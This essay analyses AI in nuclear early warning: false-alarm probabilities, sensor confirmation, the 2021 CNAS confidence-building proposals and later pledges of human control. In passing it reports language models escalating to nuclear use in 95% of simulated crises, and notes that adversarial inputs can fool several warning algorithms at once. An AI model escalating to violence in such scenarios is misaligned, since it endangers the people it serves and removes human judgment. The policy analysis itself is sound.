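The same calculation is easier to follow over 100 million hours, in which we would expect 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Now suppose that a second, equally accurate sensor must agree before anyone treats the warning as confirmed.

| Warning | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
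|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sensors that share all their false alarms | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

If the sensors err independently, their agreement raises the chance that an attack is real from about 1% to about 99%. If a single deception fools both, the chance stays near 1%. It falls to about 50% even if the sensors share only one false alarm in a hundred. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing two attacks in a hundred instead of one, which a government that fears for its deterrent may be unwilling to accept.

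The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the chance of an attack in a given hour rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, a single alarm from the same sensor would be right about 91% of the time. Leaders who wrongly believed the danger was this high would be just as convinced by a false alarm. A crisis would therefore be the best time for a third party to fake an attack, and a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime would not show how likely such a deception was.

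The United States already uses two different sensing methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars, to confirm a possible missile attack, a practice called dual phenomenology. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine, while a radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile, so one natural event or one trick is unlikely to fool both. In 1983, Petrov doubted the warning partly because radar had not confirmed it. But radars generally detect a missile later than satellites do, so confirmation takes time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a leader deciding whether to launch on warning may have only minutes.

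Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should apply the same principle to AI by using two algorithms with different designs and training data. This could catch a fault that only one of them has. It would be a weaker safeguard than two kinds of sensor because, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes, inputs that fool one model often fool others as well. Developers would therefore have to test whether the two algorithms fail on the same inputs. A military could also lose the existing independence between its satellite and radar data if it fed both into one algorithm and showed operators only the combined verdict.

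### What AI could improve

AI could also make false alarms less common. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that better automation could help operators identify both real threats and false cues in a growing volume of data. In the illustration above, an algorithm that cut false alarms by a factor of ten would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 1% to about 9%. A second independent sensor would raise it much further.

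Speed may be the greater benefit. Horowitz argues that if an algorithm recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think and would feel less pressure to act on a false warning. They could use that time to wait for radar data. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons may offset some of this gain. AI Frontiers says they could cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes or so to less than ten.

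AI could also help less directly. Closer monitoring of an adversary's forces might reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way and discourage the adversary from attempting one. Long-endurance drones could relay communications if satellites failed, so leaders would be less afraid of losing contact with their forces. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many of these benefits are speculative. They also point out that faster reactions may help when only one side has them but do harm when both do, since each side must then worry about how quickly the other can act.

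Whether AI makes early warning safer depends largely on how a military uses it. An earlier alert from an algorithm gives leaders more protection against a false alarm if they still wait for independent confirmation. They have less protection than before if the algorithm replaces that confirmation or if planners use the extra minutes to launch sooner.

### What has changed

In 2024 Depp and Scharre warned that automation could creep into nuclear operations if states did not set clear limits. They asked whether the American promise to keep a human in the loop would still allow an officer to pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without examining the data behind it. They also wanted Russia and China to join the American, British and French commitment to human control, and suggested that Congress could write such a requirement into American law.

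Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States on human control a valuable first step. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though it has continued to bring AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. These commitments and priorities make a rapid American move to automated warning look less likely, but a promise of human control leaves open how to protect a warning algorithm from deception and how much of its data an officer should see.

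The technology has changed more than the policy. The 2021 CNAS report stated that even the most advanced AI had "no ability to understand broad guidance", such as an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. Language models can now interpret such an order and plan how to carry it out, though they may still act on it badly. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

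The report's other technical concerns have held up better. Modern models handle many more unfamiliar situations than those of 2021, so brittleness is probably less severe, but nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack. Data also remains scarce for the same reason. A language model might well identify five missiles as a strange first strike, as Petrov did. But it would be relying on general knowledge about war, and its developers would have no record of real attacks to check such reasoning against.

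## The confidence-building measures and what became of them

Engineers can reduce false alarms but cannot eliminate them, so the risk of war also depends on what rival states tell each other and which limits they accept. Much of the 2021 CNAS report discusses agreements of this kind.

Confidence-building measures make states' behaviour easier to predict, usually without restricting their weapons, whereas arms control agreements require states to give up developing, fielding or using certain weapons. States may share information, admit observers, agree on rules for forces that meet each other, or limit some of their operations. A state can also take such a step alone.

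The idea comes from the Cold War. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could talk directly in a crisis. In 1972, after five years of negotiation, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which, like the hotline, took no weapons out of service. Under it, their navies accepted rules on dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, agreed on ways to communicate the presence of submarines, and consulted regularly.

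Both steps relied on American and Soviet leaders' shared interest in avoiding an accidental war, even though they accepted that they might one day fight. Horowitz and Scharre see no such clear common interest among the United States, China and Russia in cyberspace, where efforts to agree on similar rules have made little progress. Even where states do share an interest, the results can be modest. India and China had several agreements meant to keep their border dispute from escalating, but their troops still clashed in 2020. Both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had agreed, which probably kept the death toll down.

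### The thirteen proposals

Horowitz and Scharre put forward thirteen measures for further study, without advocating any of them, and discussed the drawbacks of each.

| Group | Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Promote norms for responsible military AI | Rings hollow if a state's conduct contradicts it |
| Broad | Talks between academics from rival states | Commit no government to anything |
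| Broad | Talks between militaries | Hardest when trust is lowest and the need greatest |
| Broad | Code of conduct | May sap momentum for firmer agreements |
| AI's limitations | Publicly stress the importance of testing | States may not do what they say |
| AI's limitations | Publish how the military tests AI | May help adversaries test better |
| AI's limitations | Shared international testing standards | May make adversaries' weapons more reliable |
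| AI's limitations | Joint civilian research on AI safety | May also improve adversaries' weapons |
| AI's limitations | Autonomous incidents agreement | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| AI's limitations | Mark systems to show how autonomous they are | Others may misread the markings |
| AI's limitations | Keep autonomous systems out of some areas | Hardest to agree where territory is in dispute |
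| Nuclear | Human control over launch decisions | Rules out automatic retaliation |
| Nuclear | Ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Vulnerable states may want such platforms |

The ban on uncrewed platforms comes close to arms control because states would give up a type of weapon. It would cover vehicles that can return to base, such as submarines and bombers, but not one-way weapons such as missiles and torpedoes. It would probably not apply to Russia's Poseidon, which Horowitz calls more a torpedo than a platform. Horowitz and Scharre thought a ban might be easier to agree on because, to their knowledge, no state had deployed such a platform. They conceded that a state worried about its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack might want vehicles that could stay airborne or hidden at sea longer than a crew could.

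### Shared testing standards

A military that expects its rival to field a new AI system first may cut its own testing short. If both sides reason this way, both will deploy unsafe systems. Common standards for testing military AI would give states a reference point for responsible behaviour, although nobody could enforce them or verify compliance.

The drawback of better testing is that it produces better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre do not say whether a country should worry more about an adversary whose AI works well or one whose AI is prone to accidents, only that governments would have to weigh the two carefully.

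A country is usually safer if its rival's early-warning system works, unless it plans to strike first, because the rival could respond to a false alarm by attacking it. The argument for sharing testing methods therefore seems stronger for early warning than for armed drones, but a military could use much of the same knowledge for both.

Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the United States may be especially cautious about such measures because of concern that China could overtake it in AI. He thinks the easiest ones may resemble permissive action links, the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The locks make weapons safer without making them more capable. Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet knows how an AI equivalent would work technically.

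### An autonomous incidents agreement

An incidents agreement would extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to uncrewed ships and aircraft. States would agree on how their autonomous systems should operate around other countries' forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after an incident, perhaps over a dedicated hotline. One possible rule would let an autonomous system fire only if fired on first. If every state followed it, no autonomous system would start an exchange of fire, and each side would have a reason to leave the other's systems alone.

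The main attraction is that other states could see whether a country was complying. They cannot inspect a military drone's code, but they can observe whether it keeps its distance and holds its fire.

Horowitz and Scharre accept that states may break the rules when they gain by doing so. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the existing law on attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued.

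Horowitz also seems to have become less impressed by the Cold War model. The 2021 CNAS report cited the perceived success of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but in 2026 Horowitz wrote that the agreement had reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". He expects a version for autonomous systems to work best in peacetime.

Such an agreement could help keep leaders from believing false alarms, because a clash between drones could start a crisis, and leaders are more likely to believe a warning during a crisis. But its main advantage does not carry over to early warning, because other states cannot watch a warning algorithm at work and may learn of its mistakes only if a government acts on them.

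### Human control over launch decisions

Nuclear powers could also promise positive human control, under which nobody can use a nuclear weapon unless authorised people decide to. They would give up any automatic trigger, including a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system. A computer fault alone could not then launch a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and Scharre add that negotiations might encourage newer nuclear powers to reveal more about how they make launch decisions.

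A promise not to automate nuclear retaliation is meant to prevent accidental war, but it could make one route to it more likely. A government that fears an attack on its leadership may count on an automated second strike. Without one, it may feel more pressure to strike first, or to launch on a false alarm before its leaders are killed. Horowitz and Scharre also recognise that such a government might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat. The states most willing to sign would be those with no plans to automate.

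### The gap in early warning

Neither nuclear measure limits the use of AI in early warning. A state could honour both and still rely on an algorithm to decide whether an attack was under way. If the algorithm raised a false alarm, an officer could pass it on and a president could order a launch. People would formally be in control throughout, but automation bias might make them unlikely to catch the error.

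Horowitz and Scharre mentioned limits on AI across nuclear operations, including early warning, as a general option. They also suggested that militaries could ask each other about nuclear automation. But they did not develop a specific measure for early warning.

In 2026 Horowitz raised the possibility of agreements on "human involvement with early-warning systems" and suggested that even the United States and China might share an interest in them. The details he gave, however, concerned the launch decision. He wrote that a country might use AI to recognise patterns in its warning data and still agree to keep a human in the loop for launch. An agreement aimed at false alarms would have to go further, perhaps by requiring officers to see the sensor data behind an alert, or leaders to wait for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. A government that fears losing its weapons within minutes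 would probably reject the second requirement.

### Official commitments from 2022 to 2024

Governments have made several commitments on human control since the report appeared, and the wording of some reaches further than others.

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats the phrase to describe French and British policy.

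The word "informing" matters because early warning informs the decision to launch. On a plain reading, the three governments promised more than Horowitz and Scharre had proposed. But the wording doesn't settle Depp and Scharre's question of whether an officer could simply relay an algorithm's alert. Horowitz overstates the paper when he treats it as a promise not to integrate AI into key decisions on nuclear weapons, since governments can keep humans in control and still use AI.

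In February 2023 the US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary statement of norms for military AI in general. Sixty countries had endorsed it by the time Horowitz wrote in spring 2026. The declaration resembles the code of conduct in the 2021 report, which Horowitz and Scharre thought could have some value even if only like-minded states joined.

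Horowitz worked at the Pentagon for at least part of this period, as a deputy assistant secretary and head of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. That put him in a good position to influence American policy on military AI, but it does not show that the 2021 report led to any of these commitments.

American officials had taken similar positions before the report appeared. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea of an American dead hand and called nuclear use "the ultimate human decision". The Pentagon adopted principles for military AI in early 2020. The CNAS report cites both as examples of restraint or norm-setting.

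On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not joined the 2022 paper, but the wording of the new statement is narrower than that paper's. It covers the decision but not the information on which leaders base it, the same gap as in the 2021 proposals. It also has no procedure for checking compliance, and Biden has since left office. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 gives the American position some support in law.

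### The United Nations and the treaty conferences

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, not only of the launch decision. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and it called for confidence-building measures.

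The official United Nations record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand close to a promise they had made in 2022. They objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia considered the debate premature because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed the matter among themselves. Pakistan argued that the resolution covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose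 their systems.

RSIS infers that the governments that voted against the resolution wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This seems plausible, because none of these objections is to human control itself. The American delegation had also warned that another resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association considers the nuclear vote consistent with that outlook.

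Diplomacy in 2026 has added little. The NPT review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the treaty conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

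The existing pledges also cover only some nuclear powers. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly noted affirmations by only the United States, China, Britain and France. The list omits North Korea and Pakistan, which Horowitz thinks might be relatively tempted to automate, and Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear platforms.

### Binding limits

Some critics want binding law instead of voluntary pledges. In 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control, as Horowitz notes in his 2026 article.

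A parallel dispute over autonomous weapons in general shows how hard this would be. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. The states agreed only to keep talking and left open whether future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

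Horowitz and Scharre left arms control outside the scope of their 2021 CNAS report, but wrote that confidence-building measures do not preclude it. In their view, modest steps can build the trust that more ambitious ones require. They note that governments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries foresaw dangers from poison gas and air-delivered weapons, but often wrote rules that did not suit these weapons once they matured. This history is a reason for caution about setting detailed rules for AI early.

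Events since 2021 support Horowitz and Scharre on what is achievable. Nuclear powers have accepted pledges they wrote themselves and rejected demands that others wrote, so a binding treaty looks out of reach for now. The evidence that small steps lead to larger ones is weaker. More than four years after the joint paper of 2022, the nuclear powers have not turned any of these pledges into a treaty or agreed on how to check them.

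### Verification

Sceptics also doubt that anyone could verify a pledge of human control. States keep their nuclear command systems secret and isolated, and RSIS points out that they have yet to settle what counts as human control or oversight. Until they do, even an inspector with full access would not know what to look for.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that some states may not need verification. If the United States wants human control for its own reasons, it can keep its pledge whatever its rivals do. They also argue that cheating would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice.

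This argument is persuasive about military advantage. The United States would not obviously lose by keeping people in charge of its weapons while a rival secretly automated. The pledge is meant to prevent accidents, though, and a fault in the rival's hidden system could still destroy American cities. That danger would exist without any agreement, so an unverified pledge need not make matters worse. But it would provide little of the reassurance that a confidence-building measure is supposed to create.

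Greater openness would help, but Horowitz warns that it could reveal a military's capabilities or help adversaries improve their own systems. The problem is especially difficult in early warning, because details of how an algorithm recognises an attack would help someone trying to spoof it. Governments could more safely disclose general procedures, such as whether officers must examine the sensor data before reporting an attack, though a rival would still have to take their word for it.
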